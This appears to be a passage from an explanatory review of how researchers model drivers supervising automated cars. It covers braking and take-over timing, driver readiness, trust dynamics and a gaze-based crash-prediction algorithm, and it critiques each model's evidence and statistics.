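Both can be applied to the same 3-second approach. For the driver who expects braking, suppose that she thinks the car will slow evenly and stop just short of the obstacle:

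| Driver | Gain | Looming she expects | Time to collision when she acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving manually | 2.7 | None | 2.1 s |
| Supervising, less alert | 1.1 | None | 1.2 s |
| Supervising, expects the car to brake | 2.7 | That of a car braking to a stop | 0.9 s |

Moving sideways takes 1.0 seconds, so the manual driver avoids the obstacle and the less alert driver barely avoids it. The driver who expects the car to brake hits it, even though she is looking at it and is as alert as the manual driver. The calculation is only an illustration, because the gains come from drivers braking behind a slowing car, while the Gothenburg drivers mostly steered round a stationary object. But it shows that a reasonable expectation can delay an attentive driver by more than a second.

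### Why the two explanations are hard to separate

Both models correctly predicted the main result of Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues' simulator experiment, in which drivers relying on adaptive cruise control braked later than those with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed. But drivers in both conditions braked sooner than the models predicted, so the researchers refitted the models to the new data.

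After refitting, both models matched the failure data well. The looming prediction model deserves more credit because, with the parameters that fitted the ordinary cruise-control drivers, it also predicted the average braking time after a failure, whereas the lower gain model needed a new gain. However, the looming prediction model assumes that drivers know precisely how their system brakes, which is unlikely for new owners.

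The models differ most in their predictions for when the car ahead brakes harder. The lower gain model predicts that the gap in braking time between supervising and manual drivers clearly shrinks, while the looming prediction model predicts that it shrinks much less. This small difference would be hard to detect because braking times vary widely among drivers. Both explanations could also be true, since a driver may be less alert and also expect the car to brake. Seppelt and Lee used a much simpler rule, which assumed that drivers brake 1.5 seconds after the time to collision falls to 4 seconds, and it gives similar braking times after a failure.

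A better test would use a hazard that drivers know their car does not respond to. They would not expect it to brake, so the looming prediction model would predict no delay, while the lower gain model would still predict one. The third Gothenburg experiment came close, but most drivers who crashed had expected the car to act despite their training. A future test would therefore need to give drivers direct experience of the limitation.

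In Dinparastdjadid's model, the driver accumulates evidence for braking and steering separately and makes whichever response reaches the threshold first. The threshold falls over time, so the longer the driver waits, the less evidence she needs to act. The model predicted both when drivers responded and whether they braked or steered, but, as with simpler models, different combinations of parameters gave similar results. A good fit therefore does not show which combination, if any, describes what drivers do.

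### Looming on real roads

Most data for these models come from simulators, but a new set of recordings from public roads is far larger. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) gathered 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking over from Level 2 systems in 99 car models. They removed clips in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206.

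In 65.6% of the take-overs with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. Danger often kept growing after the system switched off. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at that moment, and in 78.5% of these the shortest time to collision was lower in the following 5 seconds than in the 5 seconds before. When drivers braked, time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off, on average. A model that stops at the driver's first input therefore leaves out the most dangerous moment in many take-overs.

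Wang and Zhou then modelled how these drivers braked once they were in control. They used a formula from traffic engineering in which braking increases with looming, especially at high speeds and short distances. They fitted it to 822 take-overs and tested it on drivers left out of the fitting. Over 5 seconds, its predictions of the distance to the car ahead had a median error of 1.34 metres when the model was given that car's future movement.

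Next they applied the formula to the period before the take-over, simulating what a human driver would have done for one second in the same situation. Drivers were more likely to take over when the actual looming exceeded the simulated looming, meaning that the car let the gap close faster than a human driver would have.

Wang and Zhou provide rare evidence about whether drivers act, because they compared take-overs with similar approaches in which the assistance stayed on. But in many of those approaches the driver had no need to intervene, so the comparison cannot identify drivers who should have acted and did not. The recordings also came through openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Its users, who probably know more about automation than most owners, contributed many of them.

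The results do not show what drivers compare the car with. In Wang and Zhou's account, drivers compare it with human driving, whereas the looming prediction model assumes that they compare it with its own usual behaviour. An owner whose car always brakes late might be alarmed under the first account but calm under the second.

### Acting to reduce uncertainty

Active inference extends predictive-processing theory to the choice of actions. The inputs are what the driver sees, her beliefs about what she cannot see, and her preferences, such as staying on the road. For each possible action, she estimates how well the outcome would match her preferences and how much the action would reduce her uncertainty, then chooses the action with the best total of the two. The output is a sequence of glances and control movements. The model does not require a separate rule for attention because looking at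 the road is one of the actions.

A driver who is certain the car will brake has no reason to look up or steer, while one who is unsure may wait, because they will know within half a second whether the car is braking. This could explain why the attentive drivers in Virginia wanted to see what the car would do.

Engström, Wei and colleagues published a model of ordinary driving along these lines in 2024. Wei, McDonald and colleagues applied the approach to take-overs in 2025, relating the model's parameters to trust, situation awareness and fatigue. The approach has the same weakness as the predictive-processing theory, because a researcher can reproduce almost any response by adjusting the model's beliefs, preferences and value of information.

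### The first seconds after the handover

Some models predict how well a driver will drive after she takes control. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, recorded 15 drivers steering round an obstacle after a take-over request. The drivers barely steered for the first second, tended to steer too much between 2 and 6 seconds, and settled down afterwards.

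Sun and colleagues built their model on bounded rationality, the idea that people pursue sensible goals with limited information, time and attention. They started with a simulated driver that learned by trial and error, earning rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. Then they imposed three human limits:

- **Noisy perception:** its estimates of the distance to other vehicles contain random errors, which grow with distance.
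- **Aversion to looming:** it pays a penalty when an object ahead approaches quickly.
- **Delay:** its actions take effect up to 2 seconds late.

The model adjusts these limits to each real driver during the take-over. It compares the last half-second of her driving with simulations under different settings, keeps the settings that match best, and simulates the next 3 seconds to predict whether she will crash in that time.

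To test it, Sun and colleagues had 41 people aged 20 to 35 each take over 32 times in a simulator built around a production car. The car was travelling at 100 km/h towards roadworks in its lane, and the drivers had between 4 and 10 seconds to take over, brake and move right. The team sampled 200 of the take-overs that ended in a collision, about 57% of all the collisions. This implies roughly 350 collisions in 1,312 take-overs, or more than a quarter.

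The table gives the share of the 200 collisions that each method predicted with at least this much notice:

| Method | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with human limits that adapt to the driver | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| The same simulated driver without the limits | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Assuming that every vehicle keeps its speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

In one example, the driver braked about a second after the takeover request, then moved right and hit a car coming up from behind. The adaptive model predicted the collision 2.6 seconds before it happened.

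This is a large improvement over the alternatives, but the test included only take-overs that ended in a collision, so a program that warned of a crash every time would have scored 100%. Nearly three quarters of all take-overs ended safely, and wrongly warning in one in five of those would produce about 190 false alarms alongside about 310 correct warnings. Sun and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, which is needed to judge whether a car could use the warnings.

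They also checked the estimated limits against eye tracking. Periods when the model inferred unusually noisy perception coincided with unusual gaze patterns more than 75% of the time on average. However, any overlap counted as a match, and their definition of unusual gaze covered at least a third of the recording. Many matches would occur by chance, so this is weak evidence that the estimated limits reflect something real in the driver.

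### Is this driver ready?

Carmakers could use such models to judge, before anything goes wrong, whether a driver is ready to take over. Gonçalves, Goodridge and colleagues (2024), in *Using driver monitoring to estimate readiness in automation*, cite an international standard that defines readiness by how likely the driver is to regain control successfully. Researchers disagree on how to measure it. Some machine-learning systems learn from videos in which experts have labelled the driver's state "good" or "bad", so they reproduce the experts' opinions, which may be wrong.

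Readiness also depends on the situation. A driver may be ready to brake gently on an empty road but not to change lanes in traffic. Gonçalves and colleagues therefore propose fitting evidence-accumulation models to simulator experiments in which some drivers crash and others do not. Engineers could use the models to work out how attentive a driver must be to handle a given scenario, and set the threshold for the car's warnings accordingly. The method is meant for design, not for estimating a driver's readiness on the road. An estimate based on gaze would also miss unready drivers such as those in Gothenburg who watched the obstacle and waited for the car to act.

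### Giving slower drivers more time

Models can also be used to adapt the time budget to the driver. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) developed this idea in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, apparently using the same 57-driver experiment as the XGBoost study. Each driver had 7 seconds to take over and change lanes around an accident. Nobody crashed, but most would have liked more time.

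The researchers calculated how much time each driver wanted to have left after taking over. This buffer hardly depended on how hard the situation was. Drivers who took over within 3 seconds wanted a median of 6.35 seconds, and slower drivers wanted 5.30. The proposed time budget therefore adds 6.35 seconds to predicted take-over times of 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. For example, a driver with a predicted time of 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds.

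The rule oddly gives some slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted take-over time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A smooth formula would avoid this. The same paper gives one for the time budget that drivers prefer, which is 0.86 times the median take-over time plus 6.14 seconds.

The adaptive budgets were on average 13% closer to what drivers said they wanted than a fixed 7 seconds. This modest gain partly reflects the method, because the buffers came from the same drivers' preferences. Nobody has yet driven with the adaptive version, which also depends on how well the car predicts take-over time. If a car underestimates a driver's take-over time by 2.2 seconds, twice the typical error of the best XGBoost model, a buffer of 5.30 seconds shrinks to 3.1. That should still be enough to finish a simple lane change, but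 perhaps not in heavy traffic.

For Level 3 cars, the UN minimum of 10 seconds exceeds the adaptive budget for drivers whose predicted time is 4.7 seconds or less. The adaptive rule would therefore mainly help slower drivers, and only when the car has early enough warning of the problem. Liang and colleagues accept that in a sudden emergency the car must issue the request or act immediately.

### When drivers act, and whether they act at all

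Most of these models predict when a driver acts, and few predict whether she acts:

| Type of model | What starts the response | Can it represent a driver who never acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | The take-over request | No, because only drivers who responded have a take-over time |
| Classifier | The take-over request | Yes, if the training data include enough such drivers |
| Cognitive architecture | The take-over request | Only if the researcher includes a way for the request to go unnoticed |
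| Evidence accumulation | More looming than the driver expects | Only as a driver who would have acted too late |
| Active inference | The driver's beliefs and preferences | Yes, if doing nothing seems best to her |
| Bounded rationality | The driver taking control | No, because the simulation starts once she has |

Evidence accumulation models represent a driver who never responds as an extremely slow one. As the car nears a stationary obstacle, inverse tau rises without limit, so in the version without noise every driver who is looking at the obstacle eventually reaches the threshold. With a gain of 0.3, the calculated response in the 3-second approach comes 0.1 seconds before impact, which is indistinguishable from no response. Treating non-response as slowness may be right for someone who realises too late, but not for someone who has decided to leave the obstacle to the car.

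A driver cannot see a hazard looming while looking at a phone. The equation could therefore fit a crash in which the hazard was visible for 10 seconds only if it included the time at which she looked up.

A model that predicts whether drivers act needs data from the same situation on drivers who acted and drivers who did not. Pipkorn and colleagues had such data from Gothenburg, but they treated drivers who never steered as if they had acted at the moment of impact. Medical statisticians use models that estimate the share of patients in a trial who will never relapse. A similar model could estimate the share of drivers who would never have acted, but it would need many more crashes than the 21 in the Gothenburg data.

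## Why driver trust is hard to model

Most of the models described so far begin when a hazard or a take-over request appears. Models of trust dynamics cover the minutes beforehand. They calculate how a driver's trust rises and falls while she uses the car, and use that to predict whether she will leave the automation on. With a good enough estimate of trust, the car could send an earlier take-over request to a driver who trusts it too much. The mathematics is fairly simple, but trust is an attitude that no sensor measures, so researchers have to fit their equations to something else.

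### From a running balance to a choice

The simplest trust models are linear difference equations. Trust at each step equals a fixed share of trust at the previous step plus an amount that depends on what has just happened, such as a false alarm. A large share gives trust more inertia, so one bad event makes little difference.

Such an equation produces a number on a continuous scale, but at any moment a driver has the automation either on or off. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance during Automated Driving*, object that earlier models of this type avoided the mismatch by averaging over many people or by using the percentage of time that a person had the automation on. If someone used it for 90% of a ten-minute drive, that percentage does not show whether she steered for the remaining minute among roadworks or on an empty road.

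Gao and Lee's 2006 model uses thresholds to represent a person's choice to turn automation on or off. It extends decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a preference drifts, with some randomness, until it is strong enough for the person to act, much as evidence builds up in accumulation models of braking. The model describes people who supervise automated systems in general, not drivers specifically. An operator's preference for the automation is her trust in it minus her confidence in doing the job by hand. She switches it on when the preference rises above an upper threshold and off when it falls below a lower one.

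Suppose the thresholds are +0.2 and −0.2. An operator with trust of 0.7 and self-confidence of 0.6 has a preference of 0.1, so she leaves the system in whichever mode it is already in. Two operators with identical trust can therefore behave differently because of what they did earlier, so researchers can't infer their trust from their behaviour alone. Kraus and colleagues found that people with more self-confidence also tend to trust the car more, which makes the inference harder still because the two can cancel out in the preference.

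### Estimating trust during the drive

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021) estimated trust during simulated Level 3 driving with a Kalman filter, a method for estimating something that can't be measured directly, such as a ship's position, from noisy readings. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, list the filter's inputs: eye-tracking signals, how long the driver used the system, the driver's performance on another task, and events such as correct alarms, false alarms and misses.

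A Kalman filter repeatedly predicts trust from its previous estimate and the latest events, then corrects the prediction using the driver's behaviour, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose the prediction is 0.70 with a typical error of 0.1, and the estimate from the driver's glances is 0.50 with a typical error of 0.2. Each weight is proportional to the inverse square of the error, so the prediction counts four times as much as the glances and the new estimate is 0.66.

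The filter can turn glances into a trust estimate of 0.50 only if someone has already measured how looking away relates to trust, usually with a questionnaire. Its estimates are therefore no better than those self-reports, although they update far more often. Gaze is also a weak measure of trust, because a good film that draws the driver's eyes from the road raises the estimate even if trust hasn't changed.

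The filter assumes that all its errors follow a bell curve. Jeevanandam and Jain object that estimating the size of those errors takes a large, orderly data set, which one person's drive rarely provides.

### Trust as a hidden state

A partially observable Markov decision process is a model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. In 2020, Akash and colleagues used one for Level 2 driving, treating trust and workload as hidden. These models usually sort trust into a few levels, and researchers estimate the probability of moving from each level to each of the others. The number of probabilities grows quickly as levels are added. Three levels of trust and three of workload make nine combinations, which means estimating 72 probabilities for every type of road.

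Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, used such a model to choose a car's route. They showed 100 people online videos filmed from the driver's view, in which the car met a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. Viewers rated from 1 to 7 how far they trusted the car to handle the incident and said whether they would take over. The researchers used the answers to estimate how trust changes and how it affects the decision to take over. A planning program then looked for the route with the highest expected reward. The reward was higher for handling a difficult incident, such as a crossing pedestrian, than an easy one.

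Twenty-two people then drove in a simulator. Half took a route the program chose by accounting for changes in trust, and half took a route from a version in which take-over decisions depended only on the type of incident. The first group generally gave more positive answers in a survey afterwards. Each group had only 11 people, and the survey cannot show whether the first group liked the attention to trust or just had a nicer drive.

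The example also assumed that the car could always handle the incidents safely, so more trust was always justified and the program had no reason to limit it. If the car handled pedestrians well but could not detect a bag in the lane, the same program could choose roads that raise the driver's trust before she meets the bag.

### Twelve numbers for each driver

Jeevanandam and Jain, at Purdue University, wanted a model small enough to fit to one person's data from a few minutes of driving. In their 2025 study, 16 people aged 19 to 31 each made one continuous drive through a simulated city. The streets were quiet except for construction zones with animated workers, where traffic had to merge left. Once the automation became available, drivers could switch it on and off.

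At some junctions, the researchers paused the simulation while the car was waiting at a stop sign or red light. Drivers then rated their trust in the automation, their mental workload and the current risk of an accident from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The researchers call the car Level 3, but they told participants to pay attention and always be ready to take control, as Level 2 drivers must.

The model moves in steps of one second. For trust, the equation is:

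trust next = a × trust + b × road complexity + c

Road complexity is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, and trust runs from 0 to 1. Perceived risk and workload each have an equation of the same form with their own a, b and c, so the three equations have nine parameters. The other three parameters are the driver's personal thresholds for trust, perceived risk and workload. The driver uses the automation if her trust is above its threshold, her perceived risk is below its threshold, or her workload is above its threshold. Otherwise she drives herself. Because one condition is enough, a driver who distrusts the car and thinks the road dangerous will still use the automation if she is busy enough.

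### Trust in a construction zone

The model is easy to follow for trust alone. This example uses a = 0.98, b = −0.01 and c = 0.016, which are illustrative values, not any participant's. On a quiet road, trust settles at c / (1 − a) = 0.016 / 0.02 = 0.8. In a construction zone, b lowers the constant part to 0.006, so trust falls from 0.8 toward 0.006 / 0.02 = 0.3. The gap shrinks by 2% each second, so after k seconds trust is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.98ᵏ.

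| Seconds in the construction zone | Trust |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.709 |
| 20 | 0.634 |
| 26 | 0.596 |
| 40 | 0.523 |
| 60 | 0.449 |

If the driver's trust threshold is 0.6, she switches the automation off 26 seconds into the zone, so she would leave it on throughout a 25-second zone. If the zone lasts 40 seconds, her trust is 0.52 when she leaves it and takes another 17 seconds to rise back above the threshold. During that time she steers the car herself on a clear road.

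The timing is sensitive to a. If a were 0.99, with the same resting level of 0.8 and the same target of 0.3, trust would take 51 seconds to fall below 0.6. This change of 0.01 in a doubles the time the driver takes to act, and researchers have to estimate a from a handful of ratings.

Jeevanandam and Jain interpret c as a steady trend over time and conclude from its positive values that trust, risk and workload all rose during the drive. But when a is below 1, c mainly sets the level at which each one settles. Trust rises to its level and then stops, so a positive c does not by itself show that trust was still growing.

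The estimates of *a* for trust were close to 1 and typically higher than those for perceived risk, so trust changed slowly and perceived risk quickly. Construction zones generally lowered trust and raised perceived risk and workload. These patterns are plausible, but they come only from the nine participants whose ratings the model could reproduce.

### How well the model fitted

To find a, b and c, the researchers ran the equation forward from each of the driver's ratings to predict the next, and chose the values with the smallest total error. Then they searched for the thresholds that best reproduced when she had the automation on.

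A fit counted as good if the typical error was no more than 0.1 for each of trust, risk and workload. The model met this standard for nine of the 16 people. For 13 of the 16, it was right in more than 80% of the seconds about whether the automation was on.

The figure of 13 is less impressive than it looks. For three of those people, no predicted state crossed its threshold, so the model predicted that they would never switch modes. Two of them scored 100%, which means they never switched during the part of the drive that the researchers analysed. The third scored 90% because he or she stayed in one mode 90% of the time. A fair test would compare each score with the score from always guessing that driver's usual mode.

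Trust mattered for nine people, perceived risk for five and workload for one, with some people counted in two categories. None of the three thresholds mattered for four people. Workload may have mattered so little because the participants only had to supervise the car. An owner who is answering messages might well leave the automation on because she is busy, and this experiment could not have detected that.

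The researchers ran a harder test on the seven people who met both standards, fitting the model to the first half of each person's drive and predicting the second half. All three errors stayed within 0.1 for only one of the seven. The model was better at predicting whether the automation was on, with accuracy above 80% for four of them. One driver's model, fitted to seven sets of ratings and about five minutes of behaviour, predicted all three of that driver's later takeovers. But two of the other models were right in only 41% and 36% of seconds, worse than a coin toss. These were the seven people the model already described best, so it would probably do worse for a random driver.

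### Bracketing trust instead of guessing it

In their 2026 paper, Jeevanandam and Jain calculated a range that should contain a driver's trust, instead of a single value. They assume a limit on how much unmeasured influences can raise or lower trust each second, but assume nothing about how likely each change is. The range widens between ratings and narrows with new information.

In the construction zone example, suppose the driver's trust is between 0.75 and 0.85 when she enters the zone, and unmeasured influences can move it by up to 0.005 a second. After 26 seconds the equation gives a trust of 0.596, but her actual trust could be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.73. If we know she switches the automation off when her trust falls to 0.6, and it is still on, her trust must be between 0.6 and 0.73. This halves the range without anyone having to ask her how much she trusts the automation.

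In practice nobody knows the threshold exactly, so the researchers also estimate ranges for the trust, risk and workload at which each driver uses the automation. A small decision tree, with at most two splits, finds which of the three states matter for each person, so the rule is no longer fixed in advance. One participant tended to use the automation when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65. Both conditions had to hold, whereas in the 2025 model either was enough. If a driver gives a rating or changes mode in a way that the current range rules out, the program refits the whole model at the next rating.

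Twenty people took part in the same kind of drive, and the researchers analysed 15. For 11 of the 14 drivers whose scores the paper lists, at least three quarters of the later ratings were compatible with the range that the program had calculated just beforehand. But a wide enough range is compatible with almost any rating. For four drivers, all the later ratings were compatible, yet the ranges covered on average only 0.4% of the possible values for one of them, and 34% and 38% for two others.

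The researchers also predicted whether the automation would be on some seconds later. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen second with the automation on gets a higher score than a randomly chosen second with it off. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They compared three methods. The unaided model ran the equations forward from the start of the test without correction. A particle filter followed 1,000 simulated versions of the driver and gave more weight to those that matched her behaviour. The third was their own set-based estimator.

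| Seconds ahead | Unaided model | Particle filter | Set-based estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 45 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

These are averages over drivers, and the 60-second result is the best in the study. Oddly, the predictions are better for longer periods ahead. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that the history of the driver's choices becomes more informative over longer periods. The improvement may instead come from differences in the data behind each row. The unaided model's predictions do not depend on how far ahead the other models predict, yet its median score rose from 0.73 at 15 seconds to 0.82 at 60. This can happen only if the rows cover different stretches of driving or different drivers, for instance because no 60-second prediction exists for the first minute. The rows are therefore not strictly comparable.

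In the last row, the medians are also closer together than the averages, at 0.82 for the unaided model and 0.87 for the set-based estimator, so much of the gain probably came from a few drivers for whom the unaided model did very badly. Correcting the model as the driver acts seems to help, but with 15 people and large differences among them, the size of the benefit is uncertain. All three methods also used the road's complexity over the period they were predicting. The simulator's designers knew where the construction zones were, but a real car would need an up-to-date map or a warning from other vehicles.

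### People use the scale differently

A trust rating of 0.8 can mean different things from different drivers. Imagine a second driver who feels and behaves exactly like the one in the construction zone but uses only the top half of the scale. She reports 0.9 on a quiet road. Among the roadworks her rating falls towards 0.65, and she switches the automation off when it reaches 0.8, also after 26 seconds. The first driver reports 0.8 when completely calm and the second reports it when she takes over, so a model that pooled their ratings would be wrong about both.

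Drivers use the trust scale differently. Fitting the model to each driver separately solves this, because the threshold is then on the same scale as that driver's ratings. Jeevanandam and Jain propose using the distance between a driver's trust and threshold to time take-over requests. They argue that a driver with trust of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3 should get more time than one with trust of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, because excessive trust goes with poor take-overs. The proposal is untested, and the distance has the same weakness as the rating, because a driver who uses only half of the scale will always seem half as far from her threshold as one who uses all of it.

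A separate model for each driver also needs enough data from that driver. The participants rated their trust only when the car had stopped at a junction, so there is no direct measure of how it changed while they were passing the workers. Asking more often would help the model but interrupt the drive. The Purdue researchers also fitted participants with a heart-rate monitor, a skin sensor, eye-tracking glasses and a cap that measures blood flow in the brain, but they have not yet used these signals in the models. Each signal would first have to be matched to trust ratings in the same way as glances.

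### A car that never fails

The automation in both Purdue studies could complete the route without a mistake, though the participants did not know this. Such calm drives provide poor data for modelling because drivers' ratings may barely change. One participant in the 2025 study reported the same workload throughout the first half of the drive, so the model could not learn what changed it and missed the changes in the second half. For another participant, the model's error for perceived risk was exactly zero, both when the researchers fitted the model to the whole drive and when it predicted the second half. That person presumably gave the same answer every time, so there was no change for the model to predict.

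Because of the same problem, the 2026 analysis left out three of its 20 participants. They never changed between automated and manual driving in the part of the drive used for fitting, so the researchers could not estimate a threshold for them. If they had the automation on throughout, they are the drivers who matter most to a study of overtrust. A driver who never turns the automation off may have a very low threshold or very high trust, and researchers cannot tell which, however much of the same behaviour they observe. The researchers also left out two people who crashed into a vehicle or an object. Since the automation could finish the route safely, these two were presumably driving manually when they crashed.

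Data from a car that never fails also cannot show how trust responds to failure. The only outside influence in the Purdue model's equation is the complexity of the road, so nothing the car does can raise or lower trust. In Sheng and colleagues' model, by contrast, trust can rise when the driver leaves the car in control and sees it cope, and fall when it fails. The Purdue model also assumes that trust changes in the same way whether the car or the driver is in control, although a driver who has taken over does not find out what the car would have done.

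These equations also cannot represent trust that builds up over months. With a = 0.98, less than 1% of any disturbance remains after four minutes, so a driver who had a near-miss last week and one who has had a trouble-free year would both be back at their resting level before they reached the motorway. Modelling slower changes in trust would require a second equation, in which a is much closer to 1, fitted to recordings of the same owners over many weeks.

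### Switching off is not answering a request

The Purdue model covers only one form of reliance, leaving the automation on, and omits others, such as not watching the road. In the model, a driver whose trust is just above her threshold and one whose trust is far above it both leave the automation on. Yet they may differ greatly in how closely they watch the road. In Gothenburg, both the drivers who hit the garbage bag and those who steered round it in time had the automation on.

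The model therefore predicts when people choose to drive for themselves in a car that never needs them to. It does not predict how soon they would respond to a take-over request, or whether they would notice if the car failed to issue one when it was needed. Even a driver who trusts the car completely may take the wheel promptly when it issues a request. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to add take-over requests to the model as an input, which would require an experiment in which the car sometimes issues them.

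### Predicting crashes without estimating trust

Finding drivers who will not step in may not require estimating trust. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, reanalysed the Gothenburg test-track experiments, looking for habits during the half-hour drive that distinguished the drivers who later hit the obstacle. They developed the Automation Expectation Mismatch algorithm from data on 54 of the 76 drivers whose car did not brake.

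Researchers found three warning signs among the drivers who crashed: some had looked at the road too little, some had been slow to respond to reminders to look at it, and others had stared straight ahead almost without a break. A fixed gaze may mean that a driver's mind is elsewhere, even though she seems to be doing exactly what the manual asks. A driver who is following the traffic also checks her mirrors and speed.

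A patent application, *System and Method for Detecting and/or Preventing Automation Expectation Mismatch in Vehicle* (2020), describes what appears to be the same algorithm and gives example thresholds:

- **Too little looking:** in any 4-second window, the driver looks ahead for less than 1.2 seconds. She is at risk if this is true for more than 3% of the last 6 minutes and more than 3% of the last 30.
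- **Slow response:** she takes more than 0.9 seconds on average to do what a reminder asks.
- **Staring:** in any 60-second window, she looks ahead for more than 55.2 seconds. She is at risk if this is true for more than 38% of the last 6 minutes and more than 38% of the last 30.

The combined rule picks out a driver who shows any of the three signs. The application gives its sensitivity, the share of crashing drivers it identified, as 0.952. It also gives a "specificity" of 0.967, but defines this as the share of cleared drivers who did not crash. Specificity normally means the share of non-crashing drivers whom a test clears, which is what one needs for the rate of false alarms. The missing rate can be worked out, because all the published scores match a group of 54 drivers of whom 21 crashed:

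| Sign | Crashing drivers identified (of 21) | Other drivers wrongly identified (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little looking | 12 (57%) | 3 (9%) |
| Slow response to reminders | 7 (33%) | 0 |
| Staring | 5 (24%) | 1 (3%) |
| Any of the three | 20 (95%) | 4 (12%) |

The combined rule missed one driver who crashed. Sorting drivers by their own trust ratings would have caught every driver who crashed, but would have wrongly flagged 45% of those who avoided the obstacle. Drivers gave those ratings after the event, whereas the algorithm used only their behaviour before it.

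The thresholds in the application may differ slightly from those in the 2019 paper, because the application's rule for too little looking identifies 57% of the drivers who crashed, while Pipkorn and colleagues quote 70% from the paper.

These scores probably overstate the algorithm's accuracy, because Tivesten and colleagues developed it on the same 54 drivers, and a rule with several adjustable thresholds usually does worse on new people. The sample is also small, so even without that problem the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 99%, and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 27%.

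False alarms would matter more on the road than they did on the track, where 21 of the 54 drivers crashed. If only 5% of 1,000 owners would fail to act when an obstacle appeared, the algorithm would identify about 48 of those 50 but also wrongly identify about 115 others. More than two thirds of the drivers it identified could have avoided the obstacle.

The algorithm would also often lack the data it needs. The two gaze rules use data from the previous 30 minutes, which is longer than many journeys, and a driver who has received no reminders has no response time to measure. The car also needs a camera that tracks the driver's eyes.

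The car also has to respond once it has identified a driver as a risk. Tivesten and colleagues suggest making the automation perform less well or switching it off. In the patent application's proposal, the car would wander more from side to side in its lane, so that the driver notices it is imperfect and expects less of it. The car could also do this at irregular intervals even when the driver shows no sign of risk.

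The evidence for this remedy is discouraging. In the second Gothenburg experiment, nearly a third of the drivers hit the garbage bag even though the car had earlier drifted into the next lane. In Russell and colleagues' Virginia study, drivers responded no faster when the system wandered in its lane. Drivers whose car wanders may conclude that it steers badly but still believe that it will brake.
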